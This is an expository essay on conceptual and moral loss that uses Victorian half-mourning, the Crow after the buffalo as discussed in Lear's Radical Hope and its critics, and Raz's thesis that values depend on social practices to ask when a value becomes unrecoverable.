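# How values become unrecoverable when cultures, practices and moral vocabularies disappear

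## What it means for a value to become unrecoverable

A value becomes unrecoverable when people could not take it up again even if they wanted to, because the words, customs or communities that gave it meaning have disappeared. Moral philosophers have discussed the idea since the mid-twentieth century, often calling it conceptual loss. In 1961 the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch wrote of "a general loss of concepts, the loss of a moral and political vocabulary" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Niklas Forsberg's book about her). Cora Diamond's essay "Losing Your Concepts" followed in 1988, and in 2006 Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* discussed the Crow, a Native American people whose way of life had collapsed.

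Many values have gone out of favour. A stronger claim is that some are now unrecoverable, meaning that even a person who wants them back cannot take them up again.

Victorian mourning dress illustrates most of what it means for a value to become unrecoverable. Widows in Victorian Britain dressed in stages. *The Decline of Female Mourning Wear* (Almond and Simpson, 2023) describes a first year in black almost covered with crape, a crinkled fabric that does not reflect light. In the second year the widow wore less crape, and towards the end of that year she could add ribbon, lace and white collars. The last stage was half-mourning, when she wore the fashions of the day in black, grey, mauve and white. Some widows wore half-mourning for the rest of their lives. Women who were not rich wore it too. The Victoria and Albert Museum has a black and mauve striped silk dress from about 1890 that probably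 belonged to Sophia Lewis, a housekeeper in Mayfair.

Suppose a widow in Leeds does the same today, changing from black clothes to grey and mauve eighteen months after her husband's death. She can easily buy the clothes, and historians can tell her what the colours used to mean. But the people she meets will no longer recognise that she is in the last stage of mourning, and nobody thinks she has to dress this way.

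### Values, practices and thick concepts

A value is something people treat as worth honouring, pursuing or protecting, such as courage, hospitality or purity. Calling something a value in this sense does not mean endorsing it. Half-mourning was a way of living by a value, roughly that a wife owes her dead husband visible grief that gradually lessens. Victorians saw this as a matter of morality as well as taste. According to the Australian Museum's *Mourning*, they considered colourful or flattering clothes on a mourner "callous and even immoral".

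A practice is a shared activity whose rules define certain acts. Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) gives the standard example. Anyone can throw a ball, run, or slide into a bag on an empty field, but nobody can steal a base there, because without a game of baseball the words for such acts "lack a sense". In much the same way, Sophia Lewis's contemporaries entered a new stage of bereavement when they exchanged black for mauve, but the widow in Leeds has only changed her clothes. Rawls adds in a footnote that a practice needs people engaged in it as well as a blueprint, and the etiquette books in the archives supply only the blueprint.

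The comparison with baseball is imperfect because mourning had no single rulebook, and its many advisers contradicted one another. Almond and Simpson report that in 1879 *Sylvia's Home Journal* answered a question about mourning etiquette in almost every issue. Whitmore (2017), in *'A Matter of Individual Opinion and Feeling'*, found that the magazine *The Queen* told one reader in January 1915 that mourning lasted twelve months, and told another a year later that it could last two years. Still, these women wrote in because they believed there was a right answer, and a practice can survive much disagreement about its rules as long as people agree that it has them.

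Practices come with words, and many of those words express thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Vayrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, gives kind, tactful, boorish and cruel as examples, in contrast with thin concepts such as good and wrong. Someone who calls Jane good praises her but says little else about her, whereas calling her courageous also describes her as willing to face risk.

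The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out John McDowell's argument about what it takes to understand a thick concept such as chastity. McDowell holds that an outsider who had memorised a list of things people called chaste, but had no idea why anyone cared about chastity, could not tell how they would apply the word to a new case, because its evaluative point guides its use. Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase "thick concept", concluded that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of such a word, though she need not share it. Philosophers who think that every thick concept picks out exactly the same things as some purely descriptive one would reject the argument. If the argument is right, understanding a lost value requires grasping why it mattered to people, but not adopting it. A historian who knows why half-mourning mattered could make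 a fair guess about whether a widow might wear scarlet flowers to her daughter's wedding, while someone who had only a chart of mourning colours could not if the chart didn't cover that case.

### How values go

When people say that a value has died out, they may be describing quite different events. Its holders may have rejected it for reasons or let it fade through neglect, someone may have suppressed it by force, or the conditions in which it made sense may no longer exist.

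Some critics gave reasons for rejecting mourning dress. One whom Almond and Simpson quote called the widow's dress "a mild form of suttee", after the Hindu custom in which a widow died on her husband's pyre, and saw it as a relic of women's inferior status. Churchmen condemned elaborate mourning as needlessly expensive. The National Funeral and Mourning Reform Association, founded in 1875, campaigned for simplicity, largely to spare the poor. All these people understood the code and thought it bad, so anyone who wanted to revive it would at least know which arguments to answer.

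When a value is suppressed by force, people still hold it, but others prevent them from acting on it. Half-mourning was never suppressed this way. The nearest thing was wartime pressure, as when the editors of British *Vogue* advised readers that mourning "should not be worn too long". By contrast, if conquerors ban a people's ceremonies, lifting the ban may be enough to revive the ceremonies while those who remember them are alive, but it may not be enough after they have died.

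A practice can die out through neglect, without anyone opposing it. Between 1903 and 1912, domestic profits from crape fell by 55% at Courtaulds, which dominated the market. Frederic Forster's Mourning Warehouse in Leeds, which Almond and Simpson studied, was listed by 1917 as an ordinary draper's and closed in 1923. Each family that skipped a stage of mourning presumably made it easier for the next to do so, and gave its own children less to learn from.

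The loss of supporting conditions is the least familiar of these events. The grey and mauve of half-mourning could mark out a widow only while most other women had no particular reason to dress like one. Whitmore records that in October 1914 *The Gentlewoman* called it almost useless to discuss colour, "since so much black is worn", and black later became ordinary fashion. The code also suited women who could withdraw from company for months, which women with jobs could not do. *Bereavement and Mourning (Great Britain)*, in 1914-1918-online, names three larger changes behind these: the decline of religion, two world wars and the medical revolution that began in the 1930s. Millions of women's purchases of black dresses for parties and other ordinary occasions helped to make half-mourning illegible, though the buyers were not rejecting the custom. It therefore cannot be restored by answering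 an argument or lifting a ban, and teaching etiquette would not bring back the contrast.

Historians weigh these causes differently. Lou Taylor, the leading historian of the subject, blamed the slaughter of the First World War, while Whitmore traces the backlash to about 1880. Most real cases probably involve a mixture of causes. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because undoing one may not undo another.

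### Understanding, practice and authority

When a value is lost, people may lose their understanding of it, the practice of it, or its authority. If they lose understanding, they can no longer grasp what the value was or why anyone cared about it. If they lose the practice, they can still grasp the value, but nothing they can do would count as living by it. If the value loses its authority, they can grasp it and could act on it, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to do so. These losses often occur together, but each can occur alone.

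The Salii, priests of Mars in ancient Rome, are an example of lost understanding. In the first century, the rhetoric teacher Quintilian wrote in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920) that the priests themselves scarcely understood the language of their very old hymns, but that religion forbade anyone to change the words. The priests kept singing, and felt bound to, with little idea of what the hymns meant. This is not quite a pure example, since a priest who cannot follow a hymn may still know why he honours the god.

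A British woman in 1916 whose husband the army had reported missing illustrates a loss of practice. Mourning rituals, Whitmore points out, relied on a body, a known date of death and a grave to visit. This woman knew the mourning code and may have felt entirely bound by it, but its stages were counted from a death, and she had no date. She could not even be sure that she was a widow, so nothing she wore would have been correct. Her trouble was private and might have ended with a telegram, whereas the Crow suffered a loss of practice as a whole people after the buffalo had gone.

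During the same war, half-mourning came close to losing only its authority. People could still tell what the clothes meant, and the shops had plenty to sell. In July 1915 *The Queen* wrote that "there is no mistaking the young widow". Yet three months earlier the same magazine had told a reader that mourning was now much more a matter of "individual opinion and feeling", and that people were waiving rules that had once been rigid. The change was uneven. A Red Cross worker named Miss Henderson protested in print that working women would starve themselves to buy mourning, and that taking it from them would "add a sting to the terrors of death". Whitmore concludes that the strict rules never regained their authority after the war.

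Today both the authority and the practice have gone. In *After the Funeral*, the Emily Post Institute says it is "up to the individual" how long close relatives should wait before resuming an active social life. The people who still understand the practice are mainly specialists. Many of the people Almond and Simpson interviewed thought a modern audience would need an explanation of Forster's garments, and one found them "creepy".

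The widow in Leeds can do little to put this right by herself. If she explains her colours to her friends, they learn from the explanation what they would once have learned from the colours, and she could wear green to the same effect. If she persuades a dozen friends to adopt the code, it becomes a practice only within that group. Spreading it further is hard even with powerful support. In August 1914 the wife of Eton's headmaster proposed in *The Times* that the bereaved should wear a purple armband in place of the usual mourning, and days later the Duchess of Devonshire and her circle proposed a white one. Whitmore found only one newspaper report of anyone wearing such a band. By February 1915 another paper reported that "the white band is never seen".

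### For whom, by when and at what cost

A value is unrecoverable when people cannot restore it, in understanding, practice or authority, by any means they have or could obtain. It is dormant when nobody lives by it now but enough of what supported it survives for it to return. Anyone who describes a value in either way should specify the group, the time and the kind of loss. Anyone who claims that recovery is impossible should also say how much effort or sacrifice they assume people could make to achieve it.

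The group matters because one group can lose a code that another group nearby still keeps. According to the encyclopedia article *Mourning Dress*, widows' veils had gone out of use by the 1930s except in Catholic countries and royal circles. The Emily Post Institute explains that religious Jews still mourn in stages, with the strictest restrictions for seven days, looser ones for the next twenty-three, and some that last for up to a year. The widow in Leeds may well have a neighbour who keeps a graded code of mourning among people who recognise it and expect it of her.

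A value becomes harder to recover over time because the people and objects that could help recover it disappear. In 1933 Forster's son had trouble finding crape in Leeds, but the city must have been full of people who had worn it and could have taught others how, so half-mourning was plausibly dormant then. Almost none of those people are alive now. Whitmore knows of only one preserved mourning dress from the First World War, a lavender one with rough stitches holding damaged ribbons in place, and nobody knows who wore it.

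A full revival of half-mourning would require most women to give up black for everyday wear and employers to release widows for months. People could do these things, but many would find them unacceptable, not least because the code fell almost entirely on women. So a person who calls half-mourning unrecoverable may mean that no effort would restore it, or only that no tolerable effort would. The weaker claim depends on what the speaker is willing to tolerate. The difference also matters to anyone who judges moral changes by whether they can be reversed.

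To call a value unrecoverable is to make a claim about what would happen if people tried to revive it, not a forecast of whether they will. The look of mourning has come back several times, among Goths and in Alexander McQueen's collections, without putting anyone into half-mourning. A custom can also remain recoverable even if nobody revives it. The Emily Post Institute still describes one year as the usual wait before a widow or widower remarries. If people dropped that custom tomorrow, they might never revive it, but for a long while everyone would know how to keep it and what keeping it meant. A lack of interest in a value is therefore poor evidence that it is unrecoverable. A serious but failed attempt at revival would be better evidence, though it would be evidence only against the means people had tried.

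### Losing a concept without noticing

One of Forsberg's main claims is that someone who loses a concept may have lost what she would need to notice the loss. If she lost an umbrella, she would know what was missing because she would still have the idea of an umbrella. This makes the loss of concepts awkward to study. A stranger who passes the widow in Leeds sees a woman in mauve and does not notice anything missing.

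The problem is worse when the old words stay in use. Conant's *Nietzsche, Kierkegaard and Anscombe on Moral Unintelligibility* (2025) describes concepts that still seem intelligible but no longer are. A similar but milder problem affects the word "mourning." A modern reader who finds in a Victorian letter that a woman "is in mourning" may take it as a remark about her feelings and miss that it also placed her under rules with set dates. Because the sentence seems clear to him, he has no reason to look anything up.

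If failing to notice the loss of a concept is a symptom of the loss, then anyone who denies the loss seems to confirm it, and no evidence could count against the diagnosis. Forsberg suggests that a great many people in the West, perhaps all of them, suffer from conceptual loss because they take the meanings of their words to be fixed while their lives change. This is a sweeping claim, and his reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews fairly asks whether many people really think of language this way.

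People cannot report a loss they haven't noticed, so the evidence for it must come from elsewhere, such as old records, neighbours who still keep the practice, or elderly people who remember it. McDowell's argument suggests also testing whether people can apply the old word to a case they have not met before. Half-mourning is easy to study because the people who practised it left shop invoices, dresses and years of worried letters to magazines. Many communities left nothing comparable. If anyone can describe a lost value, somebody still partly understands it, so the known cases are a biased sample and probably make complete loss look rarer than it has been.

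## Acts that stop being possible: the Crow after the buffalo

In the late 1920s Plenty Coups, the last of the great Crow chiefs, told his life story to his friend Frank Linderman, a Montana writer. He spoke at length about raids and battles, but stopped when he came to the years in which the buffalo vanished and the Crow moved onto a reservation. Half-mourning had taken up a few years of a widow's life, whereas the Crow lost the activities around which they had organised nearly their whole lives. People who had grown up with those activities lived for decades without them.

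The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear based a whole book, *Radical Hope* (2006), on the few words with which the old man explained his silence. In it, Lear asks how a people can go on once it can no longer act by its own values.

### Hunting, war and coups

Crow hunters and their rivals both followed the buffalo. *Time*'s review of Linderman's biography of the chief listed eight neighbouring peoples as enemies of the Crow, including the Sioux, the Cheyenne and the Shoshone. The land the Crow needed shifted with the herds, so unlike farmers they had no fixed border to defend. Wherever they camped, they had to make other hunters accept that the animals nearby were theirs. Lear thinks this explains why they prized one sort of bravery above all others.

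A warrior counted coup when he struck an armed enemy with a stick, a whip or a bow before doing him any other harm. He could also count coup by taking a living enemy's weapons or stealing a horse tied to a lodge in the enemy's camp. Afterwards he recounted the deed in front of the community. Lear gives most attention to the coup-stick. Once a warrior had planted it in the ground in the face of the enemy, he had to hold that line or die there. The philosopher Charles Taylor, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 2007, quotes Lear's explanation that counting coup "forces recognition of boundaries from the other side", which shooting an enemy from hiding does not do.

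People who never fought lived by the same standards. Taylor quotes the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century and described war as the concern of everyone "from cradle to grave". Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits. Women danced wearing scalps and gained honour from what their husbands had done. The Sun Dance, the great religious ceremony, was a prayer for revenge. According to Lear, even cooking a meal had meaning as preparation for hunting or fighting.

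### "After this nothing happened"

Plenty Coups told Linderman that once the herds had gone, "the hearts of my people fell to the ground", never to be raised again. He added, "After this nothing happened."

Lear asks what would have to be the case for these words to be literally true, rather than hearing despair in them as most readers will. He starts from the idea that an event in someone's life is more than a movement of bodies, since people also need some way of saying what the person did. Nearly all the Crow's ways of saying this came from hunting and war: a man had counted coup, or prepared for a raid, or failed to hold his line. On the reservation nothing anyone did fitted these descriptions. A man could still push a stick into the earth, just as the widow in Leeds can put on mauve, but there was no enemy to take it as a boundary, so he could not even try to defend it and fail. By the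 Crow's own standard of what counts as an event, events had stopped.

Lear illustrates the point with a restaurant. A woman asks for her usual buffalo burger, and the waiter tells her that she ate the last one a week ago and there are no more buffalo. She can't have a burger, but she has still ordered one. If people had given up restaurants altogether, she could say the same words to a stranger in the street, but she wouldn't be ordering anything, because nothing would count as ordering any more. The Crow could no longer hunt buffalo because there were none left, as with the burger, but Lear thinks they could no longer count coup because nothing they did would count as doing so.

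The United States government had outlawed war between tribes, but the ban alone would not have made counting coup impossible. A young man who defied it to raid the Sioux could still count coup before anyone caught him. Lear's argument also requires that the fighting had lost its purpose. Tucker (2009), in a review of *Radical Hope*, writes that war was no longer "even viable" because nothing of significance remained to fight over.

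*The Chickadee Dream* (Shuvera, 2017) reprints a fuller record of the conversation, which makes the literal reading harder to accept. Plenty Coups went on to say that there was "little singing anywhere" afterwards, and that Linderman knew that part of his life as well as he did: "You saw what happened to us when the buffalo went away." So something did happen, and if Plenty Coups thought Linderman already knew the rest, he had an ordinary reason to stop there. A defender of Lear could answer that things happened *to* the Crow but nothing they did counted as a deed. That is possible, but it relies heavily on the word "to".

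Lear claims less than his critics sometimes suppose. In the University of Notre Dame interview *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he says that he doesn't know what Plenty Coups meant, and that he set out to imagine what the chief might have meant if he was trying to say something true. This is a respectful way to read someone, but it means that the remark cannot serve as evidence for the theory, which has to rest on what people know about coups and life on the reservation.

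### Impossible or unintelligible?

In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2009) argues that Lear failed to distinguish acts that become impossible from acts that become unintelligible. Both of Lear's restaurant cases, he says, are cases of impossibility. In a world without restaurants, the woman can still remember them fondly and wish them back, so she must understand what ordering was. For a case of unintelligibility, Dreyfus says, we would have to imagine someone who had built her life around buffalo burgers, then became a crusading vegetarian and could not conceive of anyone wanting one.

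Dreyfus also compares losing a person one loves with falling out of love. The bereaved lover is prone to nostalgia and desperately wants her back, while the lover who has fallen out of love cannot understand what he saw in her and would only be embarrassed by her return. Dreyfus calls the first kind of loss cultural devastation and the second cultural collapse, and he suspects that Lear wavers between them. People who have suffered devastation would take their old life back if circumstances allowed, but after a collapse they would not want it. According to Taggart (2015), in *Cultural devastation vs. cultural collapse*, Dreyfus also thinks that fanaticism and nihilism are likely to follow a collapse.

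Falling out of love is an awkward model for unintelligibility, though, because a man who has done so can usually still say what he saw in the woman, such as her humor or her kindness to his mother. Those qualities no longer attract him, so they have lost their authority, but he understands why they once did. A loss of understanding would be much stranger, as if he found letters in his own handwriting and could not tell what sort of attachment they expressed. Dreyfus's vegetarian may have suffered both losses, but one can occur without the other, and a historian would look for different signs of each.

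The evidence suggests that for the generation that moved onto the reservation, practice was lost while understanding and authority stayed largely intact. Plenty Coups told Linderman that he could "tell you much more of war and horse-stealing", and when the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, he urged young Crow men to enlist. He showed no embarrassment about what he had once loved. But there are few witnesses, and a chief named for his coups had more reason than most to remember them fondly.

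Taylor also quotes a Crow woman from Lear's book who said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." She meant the new life. Her remark is probably the best guide to what Lear was after. In *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman*, Lear (2009) argues that the threat was to practical intelligibility, and that people overlook this because they tend to treat the problem as one for theoretical reason. Plenty Coups still knew the old life thoroughly, but that knowledge was no longer any use to a young man who wanted to become a warrior, or to a chief who wanted to be a good one.

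Dreyfus is right that the old life still made sense to those who remembered it, and Lear is right that it had stopped guiding them. But Lear goes too far when he writes that the Crow "lost the concepts with which they would construct a narrative". Plenty Coups still had those concepts and used them to tell Linderman enough stories to fill a book, but he had no such story to tell about the years after the buffalo.

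### Why the loss reached so far

Many people lose an occupation they love without losing their sense of how to live. Taylor imagines a virtuoso violinist in a world where classical music has ended. She suffers badly from losing what matters most to her, but she can still be a wife, earn money, or belong to a church, and her success in these things never depended much on the violin. The parts of a Crow warrior's life were not separate in this way. He probably had children, but Taylor asks what fatherhood could amount to for a man who had no use for the skills his own father had taught him.

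A tightly integrated society is more vulnerable than one with many separate pursuits, because a single change can make most of its roles meaningless at once. Taylor adds that people in the second kind of society have trouble noticing this. They admire flexibility and expect to change jobs, so they easily come to believe they are helping the Crow, or a Welsh mining village, by forcing them to start again.

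The argument is persuasive as a matter of degree, but Crow life was somewhat less unified than Taylor suggests. Voget's *The Shoshoni-Crow Sun Dance*, based on forty years of fieldwork, records that the Crow kept up other traditional rites after abandoning the Sun Dance, despite opposition from missionaries and the government. Plenty Coups twice explained one of the old ceremonies, for the tobacco seed, to his biographer, Linderman. When he saw that Linderman still could not follow, he told him to leave it alone because there was something in it "that does not wish you to understand". His reply shows that he had not lost every practice that mattered to him.

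The integration of war honours into names, songs and ceremonies may even have helped later on, because Crow children could still come across those honours long after the fighting was over.

### Radical hope and a thinner courage

Lear was also replying to the philosopher Nancy Sherman, who read the book as a study of character. She says Lear asks the questions of ancient Greek ethics about a people close to cultural death: what counts as living well, which traits are virtues, and how a wise leader would show them. The virtue at stake for the Crow was courage. Sherman also hears an echo of Wittgenstein in the question of how a nation goes on after losing the concepts it used to understand what going on would be.

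Lear finds Plenty Coups's answer in a dream that the chief said he had had at the age of nine. A storm blew down every tree in a forest except one, and on that tree lived a chickadee, a small bird with a reputation for listening and learning. Yellow Bear, the wisest of the elders, took the dream to mean that the buffalo would go and white people would take over the country, but that the Crow might keep their lands if they listened as the chickadee does. (Linderman wrote this down some seventy years after the dream, by which time everyone knew how things had turned out.)

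People can ordinarily describe what they hope for, such as the return of the buffalo. Lear calls Plenty Coups's hope radical because it aimed at a future good that "transcends the current ability to understand what it is". Plenty Coups trusted that the Crow would one day live well again as Crow, in some way they did not yet have the concepts to describe.

The Crow combined this hope with a pragmatic policy. They sided with the United States against the Sioux, the Cheyenne and the Arapaho, though they had no love for their ally. Plenty Coups led delegations to Washington that lobbied successfully to keep large territories, and he told young people to study: "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again." The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought such cooperation dishonourable. Lear declines to say which of the two was right. Taylor thinks Lear's own account favours Plenty Coups, who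 saw more clearly what the Crow were facing. If Lear is right about the coup-stick, fighting to the death was also no longer the traditional choice it appeared to be. The Christian Century summarises his view by saying that it had stopped making sense "even to die a Crow death".

A people could hope in this way and still lose its land, so the outcome can't have made the hope reasonable. Taylor wonders whether anyone can sustain such a hope without faith in something, such as God, history or human resilience. Plenty Coups had faith in a vision that his elders had interpreted. Tucker complains, with some justice, that Lear refuses to choose between a spiritual and a psychological explanation of the vision but ends up relying on the psychological one.

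To call Plenty Coups courageous, Lear needs a concept of courage that does not depend on battle. He builds one from Aristotle, for whom courage lies between cowardice and rashness. Lear says that people long for goods they do not fully understand and have to pursue them at the risk of being badly wrong. Courage is the ability to do this steadily, without looking away or lashing out. This concept is "thinner" than the old one because you can infer much less from it about what a courageous person does.

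Lear's favourite example is the ceremony at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, where Plenty Coups laid down his coup-stick. Dreyfus describes this as burying the stick, but Lear prefers to say that Plenty Coups planted it, and that by giving up the symbol of protecting Crow territory "he actually succeeded in protecting it".

Lear has described a replacement for the old value rather than a recovery of it. The thin concept of courage leaves out what made the old one Crow, that a man staked his life on a line in front of an enemy who could see him do it. Sitting Bull could satisfy the thin definition, and so could a refugee or a whistleblower. The old courage was one species of this general kind, and a people can lose the species and still have the general kind. The replacement was well chosen, though, and there was real continuity in how the Crow arrived at it. The chickadee was already a figure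 of wisdom, and the Crow had long shared their dreams and interpreted them together, so Plenty Coups was working with Crow materials and not simply borrowing the white man's idea of a brave man.

Some readers doubt that the replacement has fully taken hold. Mervyn Tano of the International Institute for Indigenous Resource Management, in a comment recommending the book that Lear's publisher reprints, says that the problem persists, and that a tribal water specialist may do excellent work, know the tribe's history and join in its ceremonies, yet still not understand how to be the sort of person who holds the ideals of that role on the tribe's behalf. Lear reports that when he spoke at Little Big Horn College on the reservation, the elders in the audience asked who his people were. When they heard that he was Jewish, they asked how the Jews had survived, because they were unsure that the Crow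 would still exist in fifty years.

### The Sun Dance of 1941

Little Big Horn College's *Pre-1875 Crow Sun Dance* explains that the Crow held the old Sun Dance not every year but only when someone who had lost a relative in battle asked for it to seek revenge. The ceremony required a hundred buffalo tongues. A war party went out, usually within a year, to inflict the same loss on the same enemy.

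Voget dates the end of this dance to about 1875, but according to the caption to a photograph, Montana State University Library's *Dancers* (1941), there was no Sun Dance from 1892 onwards. The difference matters a little for Lear's argument. The National Park Service's *Joseph Medicine Crow* dates the government's sending of the Crow to a reservation to 1884. If Voget is right, they had given up their most important war ceremony roughly nine years earlier, so the old practices did not all end at the same time.

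In 1941 William Big Day and several other Crow brought back a Sun Dance. They learned it from the Shoshone of Wyoming, under the direction of a Shoshone leader named John Truhujo, and a photograph shows Shoshone and Crow dancers side by side at Pryor in Montana. The Crow had once used their own Sun Dance to call for revenge on enemies, and they learned its successor from a people who had been their enemies in Plenty Coups's youth. This seems consistent with the chickadee's example of learning from others.

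The new dance restored a major public ceremony that belonged to the Crow rather than the missionaries, and Voget sees it as a catalyst for the reassertion of Crow identity. It also preserved the older authority of dreams. Clemmer (1985), in a review of *The Shoshoni-Crow Sun Dance*, quotes Voget's view that the Crow were open to any instrument, Christian or tribal, "that promised success, especially when it was validated by a dream". Clemmer thinks Voget pays too much attention to individual psychology and too little to the poverty and outside control of reservation life, which Joseph Jorgensen had treated as a main reason for the Sun Dance religion.

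Under either explanation, the dance of 1941 was not a return of the old one. It did not bring back the mourner's demand for revenge or the war party that answered it, and Little Big Horn College distinguishes the modern dance from the earlier one. A Crow in 1941 could not have used the new dance for the old one's purpose.

### Coups in the Second World War

Lear ends his book with the Crow Warrior Homecoming, a ceremony that lapsed and then regained its point when Crow soldiers served in American wars. The best known of them, Joe Medicine Crow, fought in Europe in the Second World War. By Crow tradition, a man had to do four things to become a war chief: touch the first enemy to fall, take a weapon from an enemy, steal a horse from an enemy camp at night, and lead a war party successfully.

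Medicine Crow ran into a German soldier in an alley and knocked the rifle out of his hands. He led a squad through a minefield to fetch ammunition. He also followed some mounted Germans to a farm and, just before daybreak, drove off their horses with a war whoop while they slept. When he returned, the elders asked about his war deeds. He mentioned the horses, and they told him he had completed all four. "Well, I never thought about it," he says in a film shown by PBS Wisconsin. In Viola's *The Art of Capturing Horses*, he recalls that the elders gave him credit for that coup "just like it was done in the old days".

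This is hard to reconcile with Lear's statement that once the world of intertribal warfare had broken down, "nothing can count as counting coups". The Germans were not a neighbouring tribe, and no Crow hunting ground was at stake. It seems likelier that Lear made the requirements too narrow than that the elders stretched the word. The traditional list of coups requires an armed enemy, a weapon or a tethered horse, and it does not mention hunting boundaries, even if the custom arose because of them.

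A later case supports this. Medicine Crow's nephew, Carson Walks Over Ice, fought in Vietnam and counted coup many times, but to his regret he never captured a horse. He did capture two elephants, and he felt that these "should have counted for something". The elders disagreed, which they would not have done if they were merely complimenting a veteran. They were applying a standard to a case that none of their grandfathers had met, which is the test of understanding that McDowell's argument suggests.

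For the Crow of the 1940s, then, counting coup was dormant rather than unrecoverable. Enough old people still understood it and cared about it, but they had lacked a suitable war for sixty years. Its return was limited. Medicine Crow performed his deeds under the orders of another nation's army, and they did not protect a Crow camp. Modern wars seldom offer a chance to capture horses, and he was the last war chief. He did not think that his deeds had undone the loss. He said that the warriors who beat Custer at the Little Bighorn in 1876 won the battle of the day "but lost their way of life".

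Lear has since seen a more surprising coup, by Nina Sanders, a Crow curator who fought for a year over the design of an exhibition of Crow art and history at the Field Museum in Chicago. At the celebration a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear took this to be the old concept coming back to life, in a form that Plenty Coups could never have foreseen. The Crow are entitled to use their own word as they see fit, but museum staff are less like an armed enemy than an elephant is. Unless somebody could also struggle hard over an exhibition and be told that it did not count, the word has changed its meaning and now honours a kind of determination close to Lear's thin courage.

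People still used the Crow language when Medicine Crow came home, so nobody had to revive it in this way. The elders composed a war song for him, which he sings and partly translates in the National WWII Museum's *Becoming a Soldier*. It calls him by his Crow name, High Bird, and describes him as a great warrior who counted coup on Hitler's Germans. Evidently the old form of praise could be used for new events. Knowing the language doesn't give anyone a war deed to perform, but it lets people judge one in the words their grandparents used. If English replaces Crow, later Crow will still be able to read in English what the four deeds were, but it is less certain that they could settle the question of the elephants.

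## Whether a value outlives the practice that created it

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law at Oxford, argued in his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, *The Practice of Value* (2001), that a value needs a practice to begin but not to continue. If he was right, the honour of counting coup could exist today even if no Crow ever struck an enemy again. People who say that a value has died with its practice would be mistaken, because they have only lost touch with a value that someone could still find.

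### What Raz claims

Raz's special social dependence thesis is that some values exist only if there are, or once were, social practices sustaining them. His general thesis is that, with some exceptions, all values depend on social practices, either directly in this way or through other values that do.

The special thesis mainly concerns what Raz calls cultural values, such as those of opera and friendship, which nothing can have unless people know something about them and pursue them. He exempts the pleasures of the senses, the beauty of sunsets and the worth of people. He also exempts many values that enable people to pursue other things, such as freedom, because someone can be free without anybody noticing. Freedom still depends on practices indirectly, since it would have little point if there were nothing worth being free to do. Raz holds that all the values people can build a life around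 are socially dependent, either directly or indirectly. He says that being a teacher or a doctor can give a life meaning in a way that being a "nonmurderer" cannot.

Raz defines a sustaining practice loosely. People sustain a value if they behave roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and do so because they openly believe that behaving this way is worthwhile. They may understand the value badly or mistake it for something else. If a Victorian widow wore mauve because she thought her husband was watching, but the real merit of the custom was that it eased her back into company, she still helped to sustain that merit. Raz prefers a loose definition because people often follow a practice without understanding well what justifies it, and because a tighter one would leave too little room to reinterpret values later.

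Raz counts something as a value only if it really is worthwhile, and people can be wrong about that, so his optimism is more restricted than it first appears. If the critic who compared widows' dress to suttee was right, half-mourning may have sustained nothing good, and there is no value to survive it. Raz mentions religious values as an example of false ones, so his theory may offer little comfort about the old Crow Sun Dance, which was a prayer. Yet people can lose their understanding of a false value as completely as that of a true one.

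On Raz's theory, a genuine value can outlive the practice that created it. Greek tragedy grew out of a cluster of practices in the ancient world, and neither tragedy nor its particular kinds of excellence existed before them. Those practices disappeared long ago, but Raz says the excellence still exists. People can know such a value "even if exclusively from records", and they can forget it and rediscover it. Once a practice has created a value, Raz says, people need never lose it again, "except accidentally".

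### The argument for persistence

Raz does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Art forms and social relations such as opera and intimate friendship began at particular times, when people developed the practices that make them possible.
2. Nobody can fully understand what an opera is without some idea of what makes an opera good.
3. So the excellence peculiar to opera began when opera did.
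4. Values depend on practices because practices explain how values come to exist, how people can know about them and how people can realise them.
5. A practice that has ended can explain all this as well as one that continues.
6. So a value that has begun can go on existing after its practice has ended.

The first half is persuasive. Raz asks whether it makes sense to say that Haydn, when he transformed the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that nobody had noticed before. That would be odd to say. *The Problem of Value Pluralism in Aesthetic Politics*, an essay on Raz and one of his critics, raises the objection that a practice more likely grows out of values people already hold, so it is hard to tell which came first. Raz can accept much of this. People valued wit and generosity long before anyone made a romantic comedy, but the genre introduced a particular way of combining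 them, and he counts the combination as a value in its own right.

The fifth premise is much weaker. It is true enough of origins, since a dead grandfather explains a person's existence as well as a living one. It is less obviously true of knowledge, and Raz's own third lecture gives a reason to doubt it. There he compares John, who knows the bus timetable perfectly and could write it all down, with Jane, a good judge of wine. Jane may be able to explain any particular choice she makes, but she couldn't write out a full procedure for choosing. Raz thinks knowledge of values is like Jane's, and that passing it on "depends on personal contacts". If so, a value should become at least partly inaccessible when the last people who lived by it die, however good the records are.

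Raz does not say how to reconcile this with his claim that people can know a value from records alone. Perhaps readers supplement the records with their experience of related, surviving practices. Someone who reads Sophocles today has usually seen other plays and knows what it is like to watch a character walk into disaster. A reader from a society without theatre would probably get much less from the same text.

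Raz holds that a value can exist only if it is possible for something to have it. Greek tragedy meets this condition because *Oedipus the King* is a good tragedy even when nobody is reading it. Half-mourning, the last stage of a widow's mourning, left dresses behind, but a dress in a museum is not an instance of the practice. If nobody can now do what those widows did, then by Raz's own test the value seems to have stopped existing. He could reply that it is enough for the thing to have been possible once. That would save the value, but it would leave unclear why possibility mattered.

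### An existence that makes no difference

Raz would think it matters little whether a value still exists if nobody can understand it or live by it. He says that values are pointless without people who can appreciate them, and that a painting nobody will ever see may be good but its goodness goes unfulfilled. The value of a thing affects the world only when somebody recognises it. He calls values "idle" when nobody can recognise them, and admits to "some awkwardness in thinking of values as existing at all".

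Saying that the value of half-mourning still exists adds the thought that the custom was good and would be good again if anyone could follow it. The value doesn't have to persist for reconstructing the custom to differ from making something up, because someone who tries can already be wrong about how Victorians mourned and why they cared. A person who believes that half-mourning is unrecoverable can accept Raz's thesis that its value still exists, since she is only denying that people are able to recover it.

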